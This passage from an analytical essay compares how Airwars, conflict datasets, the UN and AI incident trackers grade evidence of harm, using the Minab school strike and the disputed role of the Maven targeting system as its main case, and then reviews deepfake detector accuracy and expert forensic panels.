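Conflict datasets record uncertainty in several columns and leave users to judge how believable an event is overall. Airwars, a watchdog that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, shelling and other military action, makes that judgement itself. It collects public claims that an attack killed or injured civilians, from sources such as news agencies and residents' Facebook groups, and publishes each claim with a grade for the evidence behind it.

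The argument for this policy is that a poorly sourced claim may still be true, and it may be the only public record of a death. The claims that Airwars grades as weak have a single source, but they often include details of the victim's life, photographs or video. UN monitors would keep such a claim in a private file until they could corroborate it. Airwars publishes it with its grade, so that readers know not to give it the same weight as a death that an air force has admitted.

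### Five grades and two other fields

Airwars grades claims of civilian harm as follows:

| Grade | Test |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A military or armed group has accepted responsibility for the harm |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources report the harm, and the accused force was probably or certainly active nearby that day |
| Weak | Only one source makes the claim |
| Contested | Sources disagree about who was responsible, or about whether any civilian came to harm |
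| Discounted | The dead were combatants, another party was probably responsible, or no civilian came to harm |

Airwars researchers assign the grades, which they call provisional, and urge users to judge the sources for themselves. The exception is "Confirmed", which requires an accused party to accept responsibility. Without that, an incident with twenty witnesses and clear video stays at "Fair", so a confirmed case may have weaker public evidence than a fair one.

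Alongside the grade, Airwars records a strike status and the accused force's own verdict. Strike status covers only who carried out the attack, and its main values are declared, likely, contested and single source claim. In July 2026, Airwars' *Civilian Casualty Archive* held 14,130 incidents, of which the accused had accepted 385, rejected 2,332 and not yet assessed 8,129. Because Airwars stores this verdict separately, a reader can search for claims that several sources support and the accused rejects, which neither AI tracker allows.

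### How a claim moves between grades

A weak claim can rise to "Fair" when a second credible source appears, and to "Confirmed" if a military accepts responsibility. According to Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023) on Gaza, weak claims there are "place-holder" incidents until more information emerges.

Airwars can also downgrade a claim. In July 2017 a local monitoring group, Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently, reported that air strikes on a street in Raqqa had killed a man. Later reports showed that he was alive, and the group deleted its post. Airwars discounted the incident but kept it on the site, so readers can count discounted claims, whereas the AI Incident Database may delete such records.

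An admission does not always settle a case either. In August 2021, the Pentagon withdrew its admissions of killing civilians in nine of 11 incidents, according to The Intercept (2021). Most of the incidents had featured in an investigation by Airwars and several news organisations into European countries that would not accept responsibility for civilian harm. The deaths were probably real, but a country other than the United States was responsible.

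### Totals by grade

The US-led Coalition has bombed the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria since 2014. In November 2026, Airwars' *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria* gave these figures for claims against it:

| Grade | Incidents | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or Fair | 1,561 | 8,264–13,360 |
| Weak | 435 | 2,397–2,821 |
| Contested | 784 | 7,879–12,584 |
| Discounted | 229 | 693–1,076 |
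| All alleged | 3,009 | 19,233–29,841 |

Airwars uses the first row as its headline estimate. Contested cases make up about a quarter of the incidents but about two-fifths of the deaths, so dropping disputed claims would leave out a large part of the alleged toll. Counting every claim equally would include several hundred deaths that Airwars itself has discounted. Publishing all the rows lets readers choose which claims to count, but they have to be careful, because the headline on the same page links the 8,264–13,360 deaths to 3,009 incidents, while the breakdown below it gives 1,561.

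### How militaries assess the same claims

The Coalition accepts responsibility for 1,475 civilian deaths in 368 incidents, less than a fifth of Airwars's lower estimate. The standard of proof does not explain much of this gap, at least on paper. The US Department of War's (until recently the Department of Defense's) *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* sets the standard as "more likely than not", under which assessors should accept a claim if they have reason to believe it and no greater reason to believe the opposite.

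The procedure probably matters more. Staff first check that a claim includes a date, a place and some sign that US forces may have caused the harm, and they may ask the source for missing details. They then look for matching US operations. If they find none, they can recommend going no further. Otherwise a unit that took no part in the operation weighs military records and intelligence alongside news reports, social media and information from outside organisations.

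The military can rule out a false accusation by searching for a matching operation. Airwars cannot do this, since only the military knows where all its aircraft were. But the search also ends the inquiry if the claim gives the wrong village or the military's records are incomplete. In one batch of rulings, CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, listed 106 reports as "non-credible". Some had come from Airwars, including one for which the Coalition had found no strikes in the area. CENTCOM's general reason for the batch was "insufficient information" to conclude that a Coalition strike had more likely than not hurt civilians. The label therefore covers both claims that flight records contradict and claims that nobody could assess properly.

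Information from outside groups does not always change the military's findings. In Responsible Statecraft's *In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths* (2022), Airwars, an interested party, described years of answering the Coalition's requests for details such as coordinates, and said that documents released later showed the Coalition had often ignored its answers. In Somalia, however, information from civil society groups led the US military to reopen the case of a 2018 strike and accept the death of a teenage boy, in addition to the woman and child it had already acknowledged.

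Two military bodies can also disagree about whether the same strike harmed civilians. In 2020, Airwars raised three British strikes with the UK Ministry of Defence. The Coalition had accepted that each one harmed civilians, but the ministry did not agree. Whether such a strike is graded "Confirmed" depends on which body's admission counts.

For 2025, the US military accepted 153 deaths, up from two in 2024, and Singh and Ali (2026) report that all 153 came from three strikes in Yemen. No assessors interviewed witnesses or visited the sites, because the area was contested. The Department of War's report is inconsistent about the strike near Saada. Its table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but the text below reverses these numbers. The total of 153 uses the table's figure. With the text's figure, it would be 132.

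An AI tracker should likewise publish a company's verdict on its own system separately from the tracker's grade.

### Known and potential causes in the AI Incident Database

Some AI records already have grades, but they cover narrower questions. The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, which annotators apply to some incidents in the AI Incident Database, has labels for what a system was meant to do, how it worked and why it failed. Pittaras and McGregor designed it for press reports that contain little technical detail, as they describe in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. The annotator marks every label as "known" or "potential", links it to passages from the reports and can add a comment explaining the choice. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* defines "known" as almost certainly true and "potential" as probably true.

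Pittaras and McGregor work through Incident 72 as an example. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software had translated the phrase as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English.

The annotator first labels the system's goal, translation, which is clear from the reports. That label brings up similar incidents, including one about gender bias in Google Translate and one about a Chinese app that translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. The annotator then uses the reports, the similar cases and general knowledge of translation software to choose the other labels. The published example leaves out the confidence marks, so those in the last column come from applying the definitions to the evidence.

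| Question | Label | Evidence | Likely mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the system for? | Translation | The reports describe a mistranslated caption | Known |
| How did it work? | Neural network | A report that Facebook had moved to neural machine translation | Known |
| How did it work? | Distributional learning (learning meaning from the company words keep) | General knowledge of such models | Known or potential |
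| Why did it fail? | Limited training data | A passage on the difficulty of Arabic's many dialects | Potential |
| Why did it fail? | Distributional bias | Known biases in machine learning and the two similar incidents | Potential |

The doubt increases down the table, as one would expect when outsiders work from news stories. Anyone who doubts the fourth label can read the passage about dialects and see that it is about Arabic translation in general, not Facebook's training data. The word "reportedly" in a title doesn't give readers any evidence to check.

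In the first batch of 41 incidents, 49% of the labels were "known" and 51% "potential". The most common "known" cause of failure on the taxonomy's page is generalisation failure, which applies to 68 incidents and means that a system performed badly in conditions unlike its training data. These figures are high for a label that implies near-certainty, given that Pittaras and McGregor write that outsiders seldom know the exact causes.

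The taxonomy also assumes that there was an AI system and that it failed. In State v. Smith, the Nebraska appeal with fictitious citations, an annotator would have no AI system to label. Other AI records have similar limits. The AI Incident Database can list *Unknown deepfake technology* as the implicated system, which leaves the tool unidentified but treats the deepfake as a fact. The database's older *CSETv0* scheme uses the same value, "Unclear", for both thin and contradictory evidence.

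MIT's tracker shows a "classification confidence" for each incident, which a language model produces from the AI Incident Database's reports. It concerns how well the incident fits a category, though a reader could easily mistake it for confidence that the incident happened as described. An invented story about a data leak could be classified under privacy with very high confidence.

### Objections to grades

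A grade can look more precise than the judgement behind it. A "fair" grade requires what Airwars considers a "reasonable level of public reporting", and two careful researchers could disagree about what is reasonable. The test also varies between conflicts, so a fair case in Gaza may have met a different standard from one in Syria. Sources in Gaza rarely name Israeli forces because they assume readers know who is bombing, so Airwars grades a credible incident there as fair if just one source names the attacker.

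Airwars's defence is that it published the change and still marks such a case as a "single source claim" under strike status, so readers can still see the difference. Cautious wording also involves judgement, and a reader cannot see what test an editor applied before writing "purportedly". A better answer to the objection would be for two people to grade the same sample independently and publish how often they agree. Pittaras and McGregor reported the share of each mark in their first batch but no rate of agreement.

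Another objection is that a single scale mixes the quality of the sources with the agreement between them. "Weak" means there are too few sources, while "Contested" means they conflict. A contested case might have ten good witnesses on each side or just two conflicting rumours, and the grade would be the same. In Gaza, Airwars also gives the strike status "contested" to incidents where no source names an attacker, so the status doesn't distinguish these from incidents where sources disagree.

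This objection is a reason not to combine the two in one grade, but a tracker can still grade claims and record denials in a separate field.

Grading also takes time. Airwars' *Research* page describes a nine-year project to publish 5,000 incidents involving Russian forces in Syria. Most of that work was probably finding, archiving and locating the incidents, which an AI tracker that collects reports already does in part. Pittaras and McGregor needed 20 to 30 minutes per incident while they were still inventing labels, and three to five minutes once suitable labels existed. At the faster rate, grading the AI Incident Database's two or so new records a day would take about ten minutes, and grading its 1,800 existing records would take 90 to 150 hours. Two editors could easily handle the new records but would probably need help with the existing ones.

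### Why AI cases need more than one grade

On the night of 2 February 2024, the US attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and one strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student. The US military accepted that it had killed him and sent his family a letter of condolence. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), CENTCOM's chief technology officer said in February 2024 that machine learning helped identify the targets. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used AI, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the officer had described.

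On Airwars's scale, the death is confirmed but the use of AI is contested. An AI tracker with one grade per record would have to choose between "Confirmed", which would suggest that the military had admitted using AI, and "Contested", which would cast doubt on a death that nobody disputes. The distinction is easy to lose even without a grade. The British magazine Prospect later wrote that Airwars had "confirmed" the use of AI targeting, although Airwars had put a question mark in its headline.

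The OECD monitor lost a similar distinction in its record of a June 2025 technical error at Meta that suspended large numbers of Facebook groups. According to the machine-written explanation in OECD's *Meta AI Moderation Error Causes Mass Facebook Group Suspensions Worldwide* (2025), Meta "has not fully confirmed" the AI system's role. The monitor still classifies the entry as an incident, and the title states the AI error as fact.

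Using three grades would avoid this problem. The table adapts Airwars's tests to AI and includes a Russian drone strike that killed three Ukrainian civilians. Gizmodo reports that several experts identified the drone as an experimental AI system.

| Case | Did the harm happen? | Did anyone use AI? | Did AI make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Rawi's death | Confirmed | Contested | No specific claim to grade |
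| Russian drone strike | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| First Kiro outage | Confirmed | Confirmed | Contested |
| Suspended Facebook groups | Confirmed | Weak | Weak |
| Layoffs described on Reddit | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| State v. Smith | Confirmed | No accusation to grade, and the lawyer denies it | Depends on the previous answer |

Only the drone strike and the Reddit layoffs have the same grade in every column, so a single grade would misdescribe the other four. State v. Smith also shows a limit of Airwars's scale, which has no value for "unknown" because it grades only claims that somebody has made.

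## The Minab school strike coded under each method

Unlike Al-Rawi's case, which had one victim and an American admission, Incident 1492 in the AI Incident Database has more than 150 victims and no admission. Its title mentions only an "Iranian Primary School", but the description in *Incident 1492* identifies the school as Shajareh Tayyebeh in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. It stands beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military, and its building once belonged to that base.

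Nobody seriously disputes that a missile strike destroyed the school. In the first days it was unclear who had fired, how many people had died, and whether an AI targeting system had helped put the building on a target list. The evidence on the attacker and the death toll is now strong, but the evidence that AI was involved is much weaker.

### Who carried out the strike

Iran blamed the United States and Israel for the strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported a week later that neither country had claimed responsibility for it, and that an Israeli military spokesperson was "not aware" of any Israeli strikes in the area. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the Pentagon was investigating and never targets civilians, according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). President Trump said that an Iranian missile had hit the school.

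Physical evidence against the US appeared within ten days, and Airwars (2026) collects much of it in its record of the strike. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public images, geolocated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the IRGC site in Minab while smoke was already rising near the school. The US is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Munitions experts at a project Airwars co-runs also identified fragments from the scene as Tomahawk parts. The video came from an Iranian news agency, a partisan source, but Bellingcat checked the location itself.

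Unnamed American officials also suggested that the US was responsible. CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike* describes a preliminary US assessment that the US was "likely" responsible and may have hit the school in error, possibly because of dated intelligence. On 11 March, the New York Times reported that a military inquiry had found the US responsible and that CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates from outdated data. A US official told the Washington Post, whose story The Philadelphia Inquirer also carried, that the mistake was probably an intelligence error about the location.

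The official US position has barely changed. On 19 May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told a House committee that his staff had reviewed 39 reported incidents and that only the one in Minab "correlated with a US strike", but he did not accept responsibility. According to an Associated Press reconstruction that Airwars archived, Trump said in late June, "I don't think it was us", arguing that missiles had been flying everywhere. After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month.

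In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were pressing for the findings to be made public. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg had reported that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections. By 23 October, a UN fact-finding mission had concluded that a US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles.

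No published evidence therefore supports the president's account, and his own commander's testimony is hard to reconcile with it. But the US still has not accepted responsibility, so a recorder whose highest grade requires an admission cannot yet use that grade.

### How many people died

The first death tolls came from Iranian officials and rose by the hour. *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026), by the Kurdish human rights organisation Hengaw, lists state media's figures as 5, 24, 40, 53, 65 and 85. Officials gave 108 by that evening, and Minab's prosecutor then announced 148. State media soon reported 168, and other outlets gave 175 or more.

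Many news organisations published these numbers, but Iran had shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out, so the outlets were largely repeating the same officials. OHCHR warns its monitors about this kind of circular reporting.

On 9 April, the prosecutor reduced the toll from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Staff could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies and needed DNA tests for many of them. The reduction is fairly credible because it went against Iran's interest. Iran's football team still wore "#168" pins when it arrived at the World Cup.

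Airwars researchers looked for a source independent of the official list for each name, and they now put the toll at 157 to 168. The minimum consists of named people, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The UN mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 children. This match is extra evidence only if the mission reached its figures independently, and it may have used Airwars's list. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, but did not present this as a final count.

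The remaining disagreement is over about a dozen deaths. The US has conceded none.

### Whether AI played a part

The US military openly used AI in the campaign. Its Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, combines satellite imagery, drone feeds and other data, classifies targets and recommends weapons, according to Air Force Times. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude was embedded in Maven and that the two together produced roughly 1,000 suggested targets on the first day. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that Cooper praised AI tools for doing in seconds what used to take hours or days, and said that a human always makes the final decision.

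None of this shows that Maven selected the school. According to Futurism, the Pentagon refused to confirm or deny that AI had any role in the strike. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. It added that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

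Several reports blame people. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said officials had missed changes in satellite images and analysts had overlooked public information about the school. The article argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because an internet search could have prevented it. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes an analyst who noticed the change of use in 2019 and recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources, who said officials had put "expediency" first and ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence.

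The strongest evidence of an AI role came in October. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as an IRGC facility, and that Maven recommended it for attack on the first day. They also said some CENTCOM staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The EconoTimes report is second-hand, the sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not published the review.

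The two sets of reports are compatible. Analysts could have left a wrong label in the database, which could then have led Maven to recommend the building. It is unclear whether the software made a difference. Planners working by hand from the same records might well have chosen the same building, especially since missiles also struck other buildings in the compound. But planners who spent hours on a list might have checked the old intelligence that a faster process let through.

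A human's final approval does not settle this question. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the decision. If that person approved a target only because Maven had recommended it, the system would still meet the AI Incident Database's but-for test.

CENTCOM's response also doesn't show whether AI passed on the error in the first place. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, the command has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, which suggests that commanders think AI could have caught the error.

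### The strike in six sets of records

The table compares the records at three points. Its entries for ACLED and Uppsala come from applying their published rules, not from the coded data files they distribute. The Airwars and UN cells marked "by its rules" come from the same method.

| Recorder | First week | Mid-April | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | No record | No record | US strike, at least 150 killed, AI "reportedly implicated" (August) |
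| OECD monitor | Three entries on AI in the air campaign, none naming the school | Three more entries, all mentioning the school: two incidents and one hazard | Another incident entry, from June, with around 120 children killed |
| Airwars | By its rules: harm "Fair", with the US or Israel responsible | A minimum of 152, set after Iran's April announcement | Harm "Fair", US strike "Likely", 157–168 killed |
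| ACLED, by its rules | Attacker unidentified, or the US and Israel; 148 killed | US; 156 killed | US; 156 or 157 killed |
| Uppsala, by its rules | Low 148, high 168, with a warning about the attacker | US; low 156, high 168 | US; low 156, best 156 or 157, high 168 |
| UN | By the human rights office's rules: pending | Pending | US airstrike, 157 killed, "reasonable grounds" to believe it was a war crime |

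ACLED would enter the lowest figure until a better one appeared, so its toll would start at 148 and rise slightly. Uppsala would keep 168 as its high estimate only if the coder still considered that number reliable after the prosecutor withdrew it. The date and place are known exactly, so each would get the best precision code, even though witnesses disagree over whether two or three missiles landed.

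Uppsala's coder would find it harder to decide the type of violence. If the US was aiming at the base and hit the school by mistake, the children's deaths count as civilian deaths in a war between two states, but if it aimed at civilians, the strike belongs under attacks on civilians. On a related question, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of making a civilian object the object of an attack. The coder doesn't need to know whether Maven produced the coordinates to choose either classification.

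Airwars graded the harm "Fair" rather than "Confirmed" because the US has not accepted responsibility. It recorded the US position separately as "Under investigation". Trump's denial did not make the strike "Contested", since Airwars does not let statements by a state or military about who was responsible affect the strike status. This rule prevents an accused government from lowering the grade by blaming its enemy. A public acceptance of responsibility, however, would raise the strike status to "Declared".

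The AI Incident Database hedges the wrong claim. "Purportedly" casts doubt on whether the targeting system was AI-enabled, though hardly anyone doubts that Maven is. "Deadly U.S. Strike" has no hedge, although the president denies US responsibility and no court or official inquiry had published a finding when the editors wrote it. The description is more careful, saying that US forces "reportedly" struck the school. The evidence now supports the title on who was responsible, but a reader could not tell from the wording which claim was in doubt.

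A program classified the same record using MIT's taxonomy and entered "AI" as the entity presented as the main cause of the risk. One of the record's two reports is a Guardian article headlined "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing", which calls the truth "far more worrying". A user who filtered the database by that field would find the strike among harms that AI caused, with no sign that one of its two sources disputes this.

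### Records that changed and records that stayed as written

Airwars has revised its record most openly. Its page logs updates on 10 July and 10 September and gives the date of the latest revision, 8 October. In an early passage, researchers explain that they found independent sources for 152 of the people on the prosecutor's list, and so set the minimum at 152, including 117 children. They later raised it to 157, including 123 children. The old passage is still on the page, so a reader who stops there will quote the wrong minimum.

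Airwars names only the US as the likely attacker. Early reports left open whether the US or Israel was responsible, but later ones pointed to the US alone. Airwars will update this attribution if contrary information appears.

The AI Incident Database added its record at least two months after the strike. Atherton lists it among the additions between May and July, under a heading that includes "military targeting allegations". The record had one report in early June, according to a list in the database, and two by the middle of the month. The opening of its description stayed the same from June to August. The toll given there, "at least 150", was already less precise than the prosecutor's figure from April, but it remains true whichever later count is right. Under the guide, editors should attach later reports about the same event to the existing record, so Bloomberg's account of Maven's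 recommendation belongs there too.

The OECD monitor was the first to publish and revised its entries the least. Its entry for the first day, OECD's *US Uses Anthropic AI in Lethal Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), said that the AI's "specific role is unclear" but also that its use had contributed to lethal operations. The monitor published two more entries in the first week. One, OECD's *AI-Driven Targeting in Iran Leads to Civilian Harm and Raises Global Concerns* (2026), attributed wrongful strikes on civilian sites partly to algorithmic errors, although the US had not yet said whether it had hit the school.

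Later news about the school led to new entries rather than updates to the old ones. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), from 13 March, states that Maven's recommendations contributed to the attack and that over 175 civilians died. The entry still gave that toll in November, seven months after Iran reduced its own figure to 156. In OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), from April, the model's explanation describes the AI system's role as "central". In June, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) named Claude instead and noted "uncertainty about the exact use", but was still labelled an AI incident. A reader who found these entries might reasonably take them for separate attacks.

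The 18 March entry shows how the majority rule can produce a label that contradicts the entry's summary. OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) states that an AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused an error that killed 165 to 180 civilians. Yet the entry is labelled an AI hazard, with the explanation that "no direct harm or incident has occurred".

The software had grouped six articles, but only one was about the strike. The others mostly covered Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The page prints an explanation under each article, so readers can reconstruct the vote: three hazards, two items of complementary information and one incident. The title and summary describe the strike, but the label comes from the other articles. The explanation at the top of the page also appears under an article about Anthropic's court case.

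ACLED's coders would enter the reduced toll in the existing row. Uppsala would keep the first estimates in its monthly file and publish the settled figures in its annual release for 2026, which is due next year.

### Where the methods part

The UN mission could reach a conclusion about the missiles, the victims and the law without knowing what software CENTCOM had used. The same goes for records in Airwars and the two conflict datasets. Airwars has no field for AI in the record's key information, and the datasets' coders can fill in every column from fragments, satellite images and a list of names. None of those columns would need correcting if the Pentagon published proof that Maven had never recommended the school.

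The AI trackers must first decide whether AI was involved in the strike, which is the question with the weakest evidence. An editor can open a record in the AI Incident Database only after accepting that a system was implicated, and the OECD's models can apply the incident label only if they link the harm to AI. In June, the best public evidence of AI involvement was that Maven and Claude were part of the campaign's targeting work. This made a role in the school strike plausible, but the military was choosing many targets that day, and some of them may have come from older lists.

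The editors still had good reason to include the strike. If they had waited for an official finding, the record would not yet exist, and the accused institution decides when to publish that finding. A tracker with a standard of proof for AI involvement would have kept the strike pending at least until Bloomberg's report in October, and would probably still list it as pending unless it accepted anonymous sources from inside the review.

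With separate fields, an editor could have entered the strike in the first week and then updated one field at a time. The harm would have been listed as certain from the start. The entry for the attacker would have changed from disputed to probably the US during March. If Airwars's tests were applied to AI, the use of AI in the campaign would count as "Confirmed", since the commander acknowledged it. Maven's recommendation of this particular school would count as "Weak", because it rests on one news organisation's reporting. Whether the recommendation made a difference would be "Contested", because Semafor's sources and Bloomberg's disagree.

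Those fields would also have separated the strike from related claims about AI. Incident 1493, another record in the database, covers two chatbots that reportedly misidentified a genuine photograph of the Minab graves, and it involves no doubt about who fired the missiles.

A Pentagon finding that cleared Maven would affect each database's records very differently. Airwars could raise the strike to "Declared" if the report accepted responsibility, and leave the rest of its record unchanged. The AI Incident Database's editors would have to revise, reclassify or remove Incident 1492, although the deaths would be as well documented as before. The OECD's models would probably add another entry, and the four that mention the school would stay as they are.

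## Whether outsiders can establish that AI was involved

If the Pentagon publishes its findings on the Minab strike, a tracker that left the question of AI involvement open can fill in the answer. Whether leaving the question open works in general depends on how often such evidence emerges. If it usually does, a tracker only needs to mark cases as pending and revise old records, but if it mostly stays hidden, the tracker needs a permanent code for "cannot be known".

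Outsiders have been able to establish that AI was involved in only some of the cases so far. The lawyer in Prososki v. Regan admitted using AI soon after denying it, and Bloomberg's sources described Maven's recommendation of the school about eight months after the strike. But the Nebraska Supreme Court disposed of State v. Smith without finding out where the false citations came from, and nobody else has much reason to look. Outsiders can often learn from a lawsuit, a leak or a mark in the output whether someone used an AI system, but they are much less likely to learn whether the system made a difference.

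### Evidence that the accused party holds

A missile strike leaves craters, fragments and witnesses that the attacker cannot remove, but they show almost nothing about whether AI was used. A bombed building looks the same whether a program or an analyst put it on the target list. The evidence of AI use is in records, which the accused party usually keeps.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who can usually see it |
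|---|---|---|
| System logs | That someone used the system, and what it produced | The company, and sometimes the user |
| Contracts | That an organisation had the system | Buyer and seller, though governments publish some |
| Admission | That someone used the system | Everyone, once the party makes it |
| Court disclosure | Whatever the parties must hand over | The parties, and the public if the court allows |
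| A mark in the output | That a particular company's tool made the file | Anyone with the file and a tool that reads the mark |
| Typical errors, such as invented citations | That AI use is likely | Everyone |
| A detector's score | That AI use is more or less likely | Anyone with the file |

Contracts are easy to overrate because they show only that an organisation could have used a system. In the first months after the Minab strike, the public evidence on Maven showed little more than that.

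Marks added by AI generators are the best evidence that outsiders can check for themselves. In October 2026 an account on X posted a video of an officer freeing a bear cub from a concrete road barrier. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Verify tool found a SynthID watermark, an invisible signal that some generators add to a file as they create it. The watermark showed, without any help from whoever made the video, that AI was involved. A missing watermark does not rule out AI, because companies choose whether to join such schemes, as *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) points out. For unmarked files, people have to fall back on detectors.

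### Suspected synthetic media

A suspected deepfake presents the opposite problem to the first Kiro outage. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether an AI generator made the video, although if one did, its role in the deception is clear.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 political images and 173 political videos that had circulated on social media between 2018 and September 2025. Fact-checkers or news media had verified each item as fake or real. Nine commercial tools classified the images, with accuracy ranging from 49% to 94%. Three classified the videos, with accuracies of 45%, 75% and 77%. Most of the items were fake, so a program that labeled everything fake would have scored 86% on the images and 82% on the videos. Four of the nine image tools and none of the video tools did better than that.

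Accuracy alone doesn't show which mistakes a tool makes, and for an incident tracker the two kinds of mistake have very different results. Calling a real video fake creates an incident that never happened, while passing a fake as real loses one that did. The published rates are precise enough to work out how many of each mistake some of the tools made:

| Tool | Material | Fakes passed as real | Real items called fake |
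|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | Images | 11 of 199 | 4 of 32 |
| AI or Not | Images | 24 of 200 | 1 of 32 |
| AI or Not | Videos | 24 of 141 | 19 of 32 |
| Hive Moderation | Videos | 93 of 141 | 3 of 32 |

AI or Not was conservative about labelling images fake but labelled videos fake too readily. Hive made the opposite error with videos, classifying two-thirds of the fakes as real. (The paper's text describes Hive as tending to call real videos fake, but Hive's accuracy score is consistent only with the table.) An editor who knew only that the two companies sell deepfake detectors could not predict which kind of error each would tend to make.

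How far to trust a detector's verdict also depends on how many of the submitted files are genuine. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that runs a rapid response force for suspected deepfakes, says about one-third of the cases it receives are authentic media falsely labelled as AI. If the other two-thirds were all synthetic, then at the error rates in the table, about a quarter of AI or Not's "fake" verdicts on videos and nearly half of its "real" verdicts would be wrong. About 6% of Reality Defender's "fake" verdicts on images would be wrong. These figures are rough because each false-alarm rate comes from only 32 real items and the companies update their tools.

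Later tests suggest that the problem persists. Deshmukh and colleagues ran 36 detectors on 100 images they had picked for difficulty, 79 of them fake. Commercial tools did best overall, followed by general-purpose AI models that can read images, and then free detectors. But some tools that ranked images well from most to least suspicious still gave poor verdicts because their makers had set the cut-off between "fake" and "real" in the wrong place. In Lin and colleagues' test, for example, Winston gave a random fake image a higher score than a random real one about 86% of the time, but only 62% of its verdicts were right. A better cut-off would help, but to find it an editor would need a set of files already known to be real or fake.

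Ordinary editing on social media also makes detectors less accurate. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of more than 50,000 clips, including over 5,000 from platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, and laboratory footage with added watermarks, subtitles, stickers and beauty filters. Detectors that scored above 99% on a standard laboratory dataset scored between 68% and 80% on more realistic material. Training on the new collection raised accuracy on other datasets by about 10%, so detectors can partly catch up, but new generators keep appearing.

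The editors of the AI Incident Database are right to doubt whether a detector's output alone is enough to call something AI-generated. A tracker that uses a detector should record the tool, the date and the score, because the same tool may give a different answer a year later.

### How expert panels report that they cannot tell

Human experts do better than software alone, partly because they can refuse to answer. The WITNESS force has connected fact-checkers and journalists with forensic specialists since March 2023. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), written by its staff, describes cases from Nigeria, Uganda and Venezuela in which poor recordings led to inconclusive results. Some specialists declined cases when the file was too poor, as with a video that purportedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine. When tools disagree, the force's staff explain to the fact-checker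 how the experts worked and what might have distorted the result, such as compression or background noise.

Experts may word their findings very cautiously. Two teams reported "possible evidence of manipulation" in leaked audio that the Honduran outlet Criterio.hn (2026) had referred for analysis. A tracker that shortened this to "deepfake" would overstate their finding. An "inconclusive" result also doesn't mean that a recording is probably real.

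The specialists can also correct errors by automated detectors. *TRIED* describes how Mexican journalists ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors, which gave contradictory results, and one labelled the original as manipulated. The force's teams had better tools and reached a firm conclusion. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) reports that a detector in Georgia flagged a video presented as evidence in a case against protesters. The experts traced the alarm to ordinary edits, namely blurred areas and a red circle drawn on the footage.

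Experts and detection software sometimes cannot tell whether a file was made with AI. Many detectors look for faces, so they are of little use on footage of explosions. Audio is hard to assess in languages missing from the training data, and some experts had to rely on the tools alone because they did not know the local dialect. A leaked call purportedly featuring the former Bolivian president Evo Morales reached the force as a recording of the file playing on another device. Wojciak and anlen add that the absence of AI traces does not rule out a human impersonator.

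An inconclusive result of this kind may still change if the original file turns up and experts can examine it again, so the case should be coded "pending" with a note of what is missing. For a clip that survives only as copies of copies and whose maker is anonymous, "cannot be known" is more accurate.

### Real material called fake

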